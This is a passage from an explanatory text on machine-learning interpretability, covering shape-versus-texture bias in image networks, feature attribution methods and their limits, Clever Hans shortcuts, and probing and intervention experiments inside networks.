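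Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture and depend mostly on local shape. The drop to 28 per cent is large, and the modern training recipe nearly halves it without any change of architecture. But the standard ResNet-50 lost slightly more accuracy without texture than without global shape. The conclusion therefore depends on the 6 × 6 shuffle, and on counting what the shuffle destroys as shape.

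Each piece in that shuffle is about 37 pixels wide. A BagNet with patches 33 pixels wide included the correct label in its top five guesses for 86.4 per cent of ImageNet photographs, so pieces of this size contain plenty of information about the category. The ResNet-50 may have relied on how the pieces were arranged, or the false edges where they met may have misled it. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their alterations can add such artefacts and that none of them removes one feature cleanly.

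They also found that ResNet-50s trained on satellite images depended more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs, and that those trained on medical images depended more on colour. This needn't be a fault. A field of crops, for example, has no characteristic outline, so texture may be a large part of what people mean by the label.

### How much was taken away?

A network might lose more accuracy without local shape because it relies more on local shape, or because the shuffle removes more information about the category than the smoothing filter does. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations by comparing alterations that remove similar amounts of this information.

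They described each picture by a fixed set of measurements of its colours and patterns at several scales, with no neural network involved. From the unaltered pictures, they found the combinations of measurements that best separated the 16 categories. They then calculated

J = (spread between categories) / (spread within categories)

and, for each alteration,

SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_clean

The Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) is 0.25 if an alteration reduces J from 4 to 3, for example. Simpler measures of damage can mislead. Moving a picture sideways by five pixels greatly lowers its scores on standard measures of preserved shape, though people can still see what it shows.

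Jiang and colleagues blurred pictures to remove texture and warped them to remove shape, each at many strengths. At similar values of the index, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping. They concluded that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues had found.

The matching is a good idea, but it is probably not the only reason for the reversal, because the alterations also differed. Jiang and colleagues replaced the shuffle with smooth warping, which creates no false edges. In a pilot test without matching, their ResNet-50 already kept less accuracy under blur (64.1 per cent) than under warping (72.3 per cent). EfficientNet kept more under blur (75.5 per cent) than under warping (72.7 per cent) in the pilot, so for that model the matching does seem to have changed the result.

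Blur also removes some shape. In Burgert and colleagues' comparison, it preserved about 66 per cent of the measured shape information, while their edge-preserving filter preserved about 80 per cent. Networks may therefore lose some of their accuracy under blur because outlines are missing. The index corrects for how much category information is lost in total but not for which kind, and it depends on handcrafted measurements that may miss patterns the networks use. Jiang and colleagues accept that their conclusion holds only for these alterations, networks and pictures.

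### Preference, reliance and decodability

These methods could give different results even if each were perfect, because they measure different things. Conflict images measure *cue preference*, or which cue determines the answer when two cues indicate different classes. Removing a cue measures *feature reliance*, or how much ordinary recognition depends on that cue. A probe measures *decodability*, or how well a cue can be recovered from the model's internal representations.

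A hypothetical classifier labels a photograph "cat" if 3t + 2s is positive and "dog" if it is negative, where t is texture and s is shape. Shape is +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog. Texture has the same values in the 40 photographs out of 100 where the fur is clearly visible, and is 0 in the other 60. The classifier labels all 100 photographs correctly.

For an image with a cat's shape and clearly visible dog fur, the classifier's score is −3 + 2 = −1, so it labels the image "dog". It follows texture in every conflict of this kind, so its shape bias is zero. Yet its accuracy on the 100 photographs depends more on shape than on texture. If we remove texture, it still labels all of them correctly by shape. If we remove shape, it has a usable cue in only 40 and must guess the other 60, so its accuracy falls to about 70 per cent.

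This pattern could come from the textures Geirhos and colleagues chose. They used only those that all four networks recognised, so their conflict images would have had stronger textures than many ordinary photographs.

When two cues are redundant, removing one can also make the classifier's reliance on it look small. If the fur were visible in all 100 photographs, the classifier would lose no accuracy when we removed either cue alone, but it would lose all of it if we removed both. Neither result depends on whether shape can be decoded, because a probe could read shape from the input whatever weight the classifier gave it, as in the world of four pictures.

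A standard ResNet-50 can follow texture in most conflicts, lose most of its accuracy when someone shuffles small pieces of a photograph, and still represent shape well enough for a probe to find it. The relevant measurement depends on what one wants to predict. Accuracy after a cue is removed helps predict performance on blurred or partly hidden objects. Cue preference is more relevant to the conflict cases that worried Yudkowsky, provided the test images contain both cues in recognisable form.

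### Do transformers see more shape?

Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021), in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, found that vision transformers had a higher shape bias than a comparable ResNet. Training on distorted pictures raised the shape bias of both kinds of network. Later transformers scored higher still. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, list a shape bias of 21 per cent for a ResNet-50, 42 per cent for a large transformer, and 87 per cent for the network from *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023). But the largest network was also trained on 4 billion images, so these figures don't separate the effects of architecture, size and data.

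Other evidence suggests that architecture matters less than training. Hermann and colleagues found a shape bias of 20.2 per cent in a network that used attention instead of convolution, compared with 23.2 per cent in the ordinary version. In the table above, the transformer and the ResNet-50 with modern training kept similar amounts of accuracy without local or global shape. The clearest comparison comes from Doshi and colleagues, who tested two transformers of the same size and almost equal ImageNet accuracy (76.4 and 75.0 per cent). The one trained on category labels recognised both objects in 23.6 per cent of the anagram pairs, compared with 77.8 per cent for the one trained on pictures with text.

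Jiang and colleagues found that their five transformers generally kept more accuracy than the convolutional networks under both blur and warping. But the transformers had been trained in several different ways, one of them with captions, so this too is only partly a comparison of architectures.

Image generators have the highest shape bias of all. Jaini and colleagues turned them into classifiers by adding noise to a picture, having the generator restore it as "a bad photo of" each category, and choosing the category whose restoration was closest to the original. Imagen had a shape bias of 99 per cent and Stable Diffusion 93. The noise may be one cause, because it hides fine detail and leaves the overall layout. Training a ResNet-50 on pictures with the same kind of noise raised its shape bias from 21 to 57 per cent, and adding the noise during testing as well raised it to 78.

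CLIP's result shows how easy it is to read too much into any one score. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a written description of each category. Its shape bias was 80 per cent with one description per category and 57 per cent with 80 descriptions per category, although the pictures and their representations were the same. CLIP was also more accurate on a set of 17 difficult tests when it used more descriptions, so a higher shape bias did not make it a better classifier.

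### Can a prompt change the cue?

A vision-language model passes the output of an image network to a language model, which can then answer questions about the picture. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues tested a range of these models on the original conflict images. On multiple-choice questions, the models' shape bias was between 53 and 74 per cent, well above that of a ResNet-50 and well below that of humans. Language guidance during training also seems to shift image networks themselves from texture towards shape, as *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports.

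In the models whose confidence Gavrikov and colleagues could examine, the language model gave almost all the weight to one cue. Yet the image network must have passed on information about both, because the whole model's answers often differed from those of its image network alone. Prompts could change the choice somewhat. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, the researchers found prompts that produced shape biases ranging from 49 to 72 per cent, with little effect on accuracy. They searched for these prompts on the test images, so the range might be narrower on new ones.

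It is hard to change how people classify these images, too. When Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore the shape and answer by texture, the participants' shape bias fell only to about 70 per cent. The unrecognisable textures may partly explain this.

Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, tested newer models on seven other conflicts between cues. Some images showed two objects side by side or one in front of the other. Some had the name of one object printed across a picture of another, and some combined the coarse detail of one picture with the fine detail of a second. The table shows how often one model, Qwen3.5-9B, followed a given cue when it named either of the two objects.

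| Cue | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for this cue | Learned tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-hand picture | 53% | 100% | 99% |
| Printed word | 12% | 99% | 98% |
| Foreground picture | 53% | 68% | 99% |
| Coarse detail | 56% | 63% | 99% |
| Fine detail | 44% | 58% | 87% |
| Blue colour channel | 20% | 29% | 30% |

Prompts worked almost perfectly for position and printed words, and much less well for the other cues. Probes suggest this is because the other cues are harder to decode from the models' layers. Across the models, probes at the best layer decoded objects by their position, and the objects and words in the printed-word images, with 96 to 99 per cent accuracy. The best accuracy was 72 per cent for coarse and fine detail and 49 per cent for the colour channels. Larger Qwen3.5 models were easier to steer. When the prompt didn't specify a cue, the smallest model followed the pictured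 object over the printed word 29 per cent of the time, and the largest did so 97 per cent of the time.

The learned tokens in the last column are extra inputs that the researchers trained and fed into the image network alongside the picture, leaving all the model's weights unchanged. With the tokens, the model followed coarse detail nearly every time, so the picture still contained the information that prompts had failed to reach. A prompt can only affect how the language model uses the representation it receives, while the tokens also change the representation. Neither method worked on most of the colour channels.

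Gavrikov and colleagues also tried showing the models five solved examples instead of describing the cue. This almost never worked, even when the models could identify the pattern. When the printed word was the answer in every example, the models gave that rule in 74 to 100 per cent of their explanations of the examples, but followed it only 3 to 35 per cent of the time when classifying a new picture.

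## Can feature attribution show which concept a model uses?

Conflict images and cue-removal tests start with a cue that someone already suspects. Feature attribution instead starts with a single prediction and scores every pixel or word by how much it contributed to the output, so it might reveal a shortcut that nobody had thought of. For pictures, researchers usually display the scores as a *saliency map*, in which the highest-scoring pixels are the brightest.

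### How the methods compute their scores

Let F(x) be a model's score for one class, and let x_i be one feature of the input, such as a pixel's brightness. The simplest attribution is the *gradient*, ∂F/∂x_i, which is how fast the score changes as the feature changes. It can mislead when the score has levelled off. If either of two features is enough for a confident "yes" and the input has both, changing one of them slightly does not change the score, so both gradients are zero.

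*Integrated gradients* tries to avoid this by comparing the input with a *baseline* b, such as a black picture. It follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by how far the feature has moved:

A_i = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂x_i dα

*Shapley values* switch features from the baseline to the input one at a time. Let v(S) be the score when the features in the set S have their input values and the rest have baseline values. A feature's contribution is how much the score changes when it joins the set. This can depend on the order, so the method averages over all orders. With p features,

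A_i = Σ_S [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. A popular method called SHAP estimates these values, usually with baselines from the training data. As *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains, both approaches come from game theory, where they divide a shared cost. The features' scores add up to F(x) − F(b), like shares of a bill.

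Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a different method, LIME. For a picture, it greys out random selections of patches and records the model's scores. Let z list the patches, with 1 for visible and 0 for grey. LIME then looks for weights w that minimise

Σ_z π(z) · [F(z) − w · z]²

where π(z) gives more influence to versions closer to the original. It keeps only a few weights, so that people can read the result.

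The world of four pictures shows what some of these scores can reveal. Let c be 1 for red and 0 for green, and let s be 1 for a triangle and 0 for a circle. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the attribution to colour and then to shape for the label of the red triangle, with the green circle as the baseline.

| Rule | F | Gradient | Integrated gradients and Shapley values | Label for a red circle |
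|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | c | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | yes |
| Shape | s | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | no |
| Both | c·s | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | no |
| Either | c + s − c·s | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | yes |

All the methods in the table distinguish the colour rule from the shape rule, which accuracy on the training pictures cannot do. But integrated gradients and Shapley values give identical scores for "both" and "either", two rules that disagree about every conflict case. The gradient distinguishes those two, but under "either" it is zero for both features, even though the rule uses both.

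### Snow, copyright tags and X-ray markers

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs with snow behind every wolf and none behind the huskies. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, then showed them the same predictions with LIME's explanations.

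| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The students were looking at the photographs for the second time, and no comparison group took a second look without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look itself.

In another test, Ribeiro and colleagues used a classifier that separated Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94 per cent held-out accuracy. LIME gave weight to words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, almost all of them atheist. A version trained with many such words removed did worse on the held-out posts (88.6 per cent) but better on a separate set of religious and atheist texts (69.0 per cent, compared with 57.3). People shown explanations from both versions were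 good at picking the one that generalised better, even though it had lower held-out accuracy.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a shortcut that nobody had planted. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a model's score back through its layers and divides it among the pixels. An older type of image classifier was very accurate on horses, but its maps were brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. The tags had gone unnoticed in this widely used set of 9,963 pictures. Cutting out the tag weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting one onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse". A neural network trained on the same photographs highlighted the horse and rider, and its prediction hardly changed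 when the tag was missing.

The paper's title refers to Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had been responding to the questioner's posture.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. Their training sets took the positive images from one source and the negative images from another, so a network could use any difference between the sources as a shortcut. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained similar networks in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, and these lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Saliency maps for the networks sometimes highlighted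 the lungs, but they also often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. The style of these letters differed between the sources.

DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose about a millionfold for the negative one. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times. None of these swaps lowered the positive image's odds as much, and only about four raised the negative image's odds as much. This is strong evidence that the model relied on the letters, though the figures come from a single pair of images.

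The external test alone would have been less informative, because a drop in accuracy doesn't identify the shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues also found that some possible shortcuts, such as the patient's position, carried over between their datasets, so some of the performance that remained at other hospitals may have come from shortcuts too.

### A location is not a concept

Snow, tags and letters are relatively easy to find because they are in different places from the wolf, the horse and the lungs. But a cat's outline and its fur largely occupy the same pixels, so a map could highlight the cat whether the network classified it by shape or by texture. A map for Hibbard's happiness recogniser might highlight the mouth whether the recogniser had learned to identify smiling people or just a curve that molecular smileys also have.

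Some cues have no location in the image. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that LIME's patches could not explain a model that labels sepia pictures "retro". *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports a similar problem in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays. Its positive and negative images differed in sharpness and contrast, which a network could use as shortcuts. The study found neither shortcut in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

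Engineers can also train a network so that its maps fall on the object people care about. According to *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), this can reduce reliance on shortcuts in a patch or the background, but the evidence is weaker for shortcuts based on colour spread across the picture. The training used gradient maps. Afterwards, closely related gradient methods reliably gave more plausible maps, but methods that alter the input, such as LIME, improved less reliably. Some of the improvement may therefore have been in the maps rather than in the rule the network classifies by.

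### Does the map depend on what the network learned?

A saliency map can highlight the right object even if the method that produced it uses almost nothing the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests for this. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer starting at the output, and checks whether the map changes. The second compares maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps from one that has memorised shuffled labels.

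Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed when random weights replaced the trained ones, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without training.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. A bird was still visible in its maps after the researchers had randomised many layers, but the scores' signs had changed so much that their rank correlation with the original scores was about zero. The bird stayed visible because the method multiplies the average gradient by x_i − b_i, the difference between the input and the baseline. With a black baseline, a bright bird shows through almost whatever the gradients are. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image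 and text classification* (2021) uses this point to defend integrated gradients, and argues that the method doesn't necessarily act as an edge detector.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the original test's results depend on the pictures used. If a picture contains only one object, a good map and an edge detector will both highlight it. The study therefore used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a geometric shape, where only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version, highlighting the digit for a network trained to classify digits and the shape for one trained to classify shapes. This is a fair reply to the original test, but because the digit and the shape were in different places, the new test doesn't address concepts that share the same pixels.

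### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a shortcut to one class of images in sets of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check whether a network relied on it, they added the shortcut to images from other classes. They classed the network as reliant if more than 85 per cent of its predictions for these images switched to the class with the shortcut, and as normal if fewer than 10 per cent did.

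When a picture contained the tag, the maps highlighted it both for networks that relied on it and for normal networks, which ignored it. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For hand X-rays, the four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on the reliant networks and between 0.46 and 0.61 on the normal ones. None of the four methods was reliable for the blurred background. *Feature salience* (2026) argues more generally that explanations depend on how prominent a feature is, rather than how informative it is for the task.

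Next, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings for a classifier that relied on a shortcut.

| What people saw | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about possible shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient maps, averaged over noisy copies | 3 | 3 |
| The most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
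| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that people rejected the classifier only when they had TCAV and already knew which shortcuts to consider. The other explanations helped somewhat, lowering the median rating from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who saw influential training pictures also gave a normal classifier a 3.

TCAV, which Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018, scores concepts rather than pixels. Someone supplies examples with a concept, such as pictures containing a tag, and examples without it. A linear probe trained to separate the two sets gives a direction v in the network's internal activity. TCAV then computes how the class score would respond to a small step in that direction:

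∇g(φ(x)) · v

where g turns the representation φ(x) into the class score. The TCAV score is the share of a class's inputs for which this number is positive.

Unlike a probe alone, TCAV takes account of how the output responds. It raised fewer false alarms than the attribution maps. In principle it can also handle a concept with no location, though it struggled with blur even when the researchers tested for it. Its main drawback is that, as with cue tests, someone has to think of the concept first, which attribution seemed to make unnecessary.

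*Hide and Seek* (2026) offers a partial solution. It scores a fixed list of ordinary concepts, 26 for a set of celebrity faces and 103 for a set of everyday scenes. The researchers planted shortcuts of different strengths and measured each network's accuracy on pictures without them. Networks that did worse on these pictures also had lower concept scores, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82. A drop in those scores might alert engineers that a network is using something else, but they would still have to find out what.

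Comparing many attribution maps at once is more promising than inspecting them one by one. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the maps for each class by similarity and found a cluster of aeroplane pictures where the neural network was using the padding around the image. They had missed this when they looked through maps for all 20 classes by eye. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, so in this case attribution revealed a real shortcut that nobody had suspected.

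Later methods make such searches more systematic. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) averages the scores within meaningful parts of each picture, and can find shortcuts that occur in only a small fraction of pictures. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides pictures into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and uses statistical tests to compare networks across a whole dataset. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) looks for unusual attributions in classifiers that use both pictures and text. At one setting it detected 81 per cent of planted text shortcuts and raised false alarms on 4.4 per cent of ordinary inputs in one dataset and 6.7 per cent in the other. These results are encouraging, but mostly for shortcuts that occupy a definite part of the input.

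### Five per cent of the pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* that a faithful explanation could look like nonsense. This matters because people tend to trust a map that highlights something sensible. The researchers removed pixels from small photographs one at a time, each time choosing the one that least affected the network's confidence, until only 5 per cent were left (about 51 of 1,024). One network was 92.5 per cent accurate on both the full photographs and these remnants. Four people who tried to classify such remnants averaged 19.2 per cent.

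On ImageNet photographs, another network needed an average of about 9 per cent of the picture to be at least 90 per cent confident. Those pixels were often outside the object. For a pizza, they were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table behind it.

A sufficient subset of pixels need not be what the network relies on when it sees the whole photograph, because other subsets may also be sufficient. A second search method found different ones, with more pixels near the edges. Carter and colleagues also trained new networks on the remnants alone. These were about as accurate as networks trained on full photographs, which the researchers took as evidence that the remnants contain real statistical patterns. But the way the pixels were selected may have contributed to this accuracy, since the method kept those that best supported the first network's answer, and their positions could reveal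 the class.

Their most relevant result for underspecification came from comparing two networks. One ResNet-18 classified its own remnants with 94.8 per cent accuracy. Another with the same design, trained on the same data from different starting weights, classified the first network's remnants with only 25.8 per cent accuracy. The two networks had similar accuracy on full photographs but relied on different evidence.

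### Equal attributions, opposite slopes

Even a method that depends on the trained network can give the same score to networks that behave differently. Suppose a network F has a single input feature, the brightness of a watermark, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The feature's integrated gradient and Shapley value are both F(1) − F(0), so two networks that agree at 0 and 1 get the same score even if they differ at the values in between.

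| F(x) | F(0) | F(1) | Attribution | Slope at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2x − x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3x − 2x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 4x − 4x² | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

The first three functions have the same attribution. But if the watermark becomes slightly brighter, the first score rises, the second barely changes and the third falls. The fourth function has an attribution of zero even though it is the most sensitive to a small change.

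In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general result about methods that are *complete* and *linear*, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for the baseline. A method is linear if, when the model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

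The proof uses the freedom that a flexible model has away from the input. Choose any behaviour near the input, such as a rising score. By bending the function elsewhere, one can give the feature any attribution without changing that behaviour. So for any two behaviours, such as rising and falling, there are models that differ in exactly this way but have the same attribution. Any test that uses only the attribution to decide between them must satisfy

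sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Here sensitivity is the test's worst-case chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is its worst-case chance of correctly reporting that a behaviour is absent. Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1.

This is a worst-case result, and training doesn't produce arbitrary functions, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on eight datasets. They used each method's attributions to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images. The image test scored single pixels, and a tag or a patch of snow covers many, so the poor image results are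 weaker evidence against these methods than they seem.

The theorem also concerns small changes near the input, and pasting a tag onto a Ferrari is a large change. When there is only one feature, its attribution equals the effect of changing it from the baseline, but this may not hold when there are several. In the table for the red triangle, the "both" and "either" rules each give colour an attribution of ½, yet turning the triangle green lowers the score by 1 under "both" and by 0 under "either".

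Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, proved that for some classifiers Shapley values rank features that are irrelevant to a prediction above relevant ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when two correlated features are equally useful, retraining the model can reverse their order about half the time, so no complete ranking can be both faithful to each model and stable across models. But some of these reversals may be accurate, because the retrained models may rely on different features, as Reynolds's two pigeons did.

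### Testing what a map suggests

An attribution is best treated as a hypothesis about what a model relies on, and the way to test it is to alter the input. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many alterations this could take. Suppose an engineer changes one feature at random within a range δ, and wants to detect any effect on the output of at least ε. If the output can't change faster than L times the feature, n tries will detect the effect with a probability of at least

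1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five tries give a 92 per cent chance. Testing ten features together takes roughly 20,000 tries, because the number of tries grows exponentially with the number of features. A map can therefore save a lot of work by narrowing the choice to a few features to alter, even if it's wrong about how they affect the output.

*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a defence of attribution, says that in extreme cases a single test image can expose a classifier like the one that used the copyright tag. A single map can raise that suspicion but cannot confirm it, because Adebayo and colleagues' maps also highlighted tags that normal networks ignored. Only altering the pictures would show whether a network uses the tag. The alterations need controls, such as DeGrave and colleagues' random patches, because a network may react to the editing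 itself.

When two concepts share the same pixels, engineers also have to decide which alteration would separate them. If a map highlights a cat, covering the cat would remove both its shape and its texture, so the score could fall whether the model classifies by shape or by texture. Giving the cat an elephant's skin would separate the two, but engineers can't get that test from the map alone, because they first have to think of both concepts.

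## Can experiments inside the network settle the question?

An attribution map can't separate two concepts that share the same pixels, but a network may still represent them separately. Researchers can read a network's internal activity, change it and observe how the output changes. If a network represents a cat's shape and its texture in different parts of its activity, changing only one part could reveal whether shape or texture determines the label, without the need for an image that combines a cat's shape with an elephant's skin.

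### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe can detect a feature that has no effect on the network's output, as in the world of four pictures. A probe is also a trained classifier, so some of its accuracy may come from memorising.

To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, an early language model, for each word's part of speech. They compared this with a *control task*, which randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and uses the same tag wherever the word appears. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can learn them only by memorising words. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

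| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech. But the more flexible one can memorise nearly any assignment of tags to words, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about how ELMo represents grammar.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike natural language, because they always give a word like "love" the same tag, although in real sentences it can be a noun or a verb. The objection is fair, but researchers can design controls for the specific shortcut a probe might use. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed.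 States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising only a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. At the layers they focused on, all 50 real probes outperformed their controls, with an average advantage in AUC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

### Searching for what a model knows

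Probes need labelled examples, and people can't supply labels for questions they can't answer themselves. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed *contrast-consistent search* as a way to find out what a language model knows without using labels. It pairs each question with the answers "Yes" and "No", records the model's activity for both versions, and trains a probe to give them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that minimise

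[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalises a probe that puts both probabilities near 0.5. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than the model's knowledge to fit this pattern.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that a probe can minimise the contrast-consistent search loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. Let h be 1 for questions that mention an animal and 0 for all others. A probe that outputs p⁺ = h when a question is paired with "yes" and p⁻ = 1 − h when it is paired with "no" makes both terms of the loss zero, although h has nothing to do with the right answer. The search is therefore underspecified, like learning from labelled examples, and which feature it finds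 depends on inductive bias.

To see which features contrast-consistent search finds in practice, they tested it on film reviews using Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The search and two simpler unsupervised methods were good at telling positive reviews from negative ones without these words, but all three did no better than chance once the words were added. The simpler methods instead separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed", and so did contrast-consistent search from many of its random starting points.

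Such words are unlikely in real data, so the researchers also tried inserting the opinion of a character called Alice, again at random. The methods then mostly recovered Alice's opinion. The model still represented whether the review was positive, but less prominently, as a smaller division within each of the two groups created by Alice's opinion. A model trained to follow instructions was less easily affected, and Alice had to repeat the opinion several times before the result was as clear. Unsupervised search seems to find whatever is most prominent in φ, which may or may not be what the model represents as true.

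### Removing a feature

One way to test whether a model uses a feature is to delete it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this in BERT as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the feature from the model's activity.
2. Remove the directions in the activity that the probe relies on.
3. Repeat until a new linear probe does hardly better than always guessing the commonest value.
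4. Pass the altered activity on to the rest of the model and see how much the output changes.

Deleting part of the activity could do damage regardless of what that part contained, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. With its activity unaltered, BERT predicted words with about 94 per cent accuracy.

| Feature removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy beforehand | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, feature removed |
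|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76.0% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Parts of speech, 45 kinds | 585 | 89.5% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Parts of speech, 12 kinds | 264 | 92.3% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 133 | 93.5% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Where phrases begin | 36 | 85.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. Yet removing this information did not harm BERT's performance. The strongest evidence that BERT relies on a property is for parts of speech, because removing that information did much more damage than removing random directions. Elazar and colleagues also count grammatical relations as important, but removing them meant removing 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and random removal was almost as destructive.

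In these tests BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's original training, removing phrase beginnings lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent, slightly more than random removal did. So a model may use a feature to some extent in one task but not in another.

Amnesic probing can remove too little or too much. It removes only what a linear probe can find, and in the chest X-ray networks a nonlinear probe could still predict race after a similar procedure. It can also remove features correlated with the target. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the deleted feature back as an extra input and retrained the last step. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but only to 73.8 per cent for grammatical relations, so deleting grammatical relations had also removed other useful information.

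### Swapping one feature between two inputs

Deletion can show that a network needs some information, but not how the network uses it. An *interchange intervention* tests a more specific hypothesis about that use. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. Researchers run the network on a *source* input and record part of its activity. Then they run it on a *base* input, overwrite the same part with the recorded values, and compare the output with what the hypothesis predicts.

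Suppose a network in the world of four pictures has two internal units,

h₁ = c + s and h₂ = c − s

where c is +1 for red and −1 for green, and s is +1 for a triangle and −1 for a circle. If the network classifies by colour, its score is h₁ + h₂, which equals 2c. If it classifies by shape, its score is h₁ − h₂, which equals 2s. It answers "yes" when the score is positive. Let the base be the green circle, with activity (−2, 0), and the source the red triangle, with activity (2, 0).

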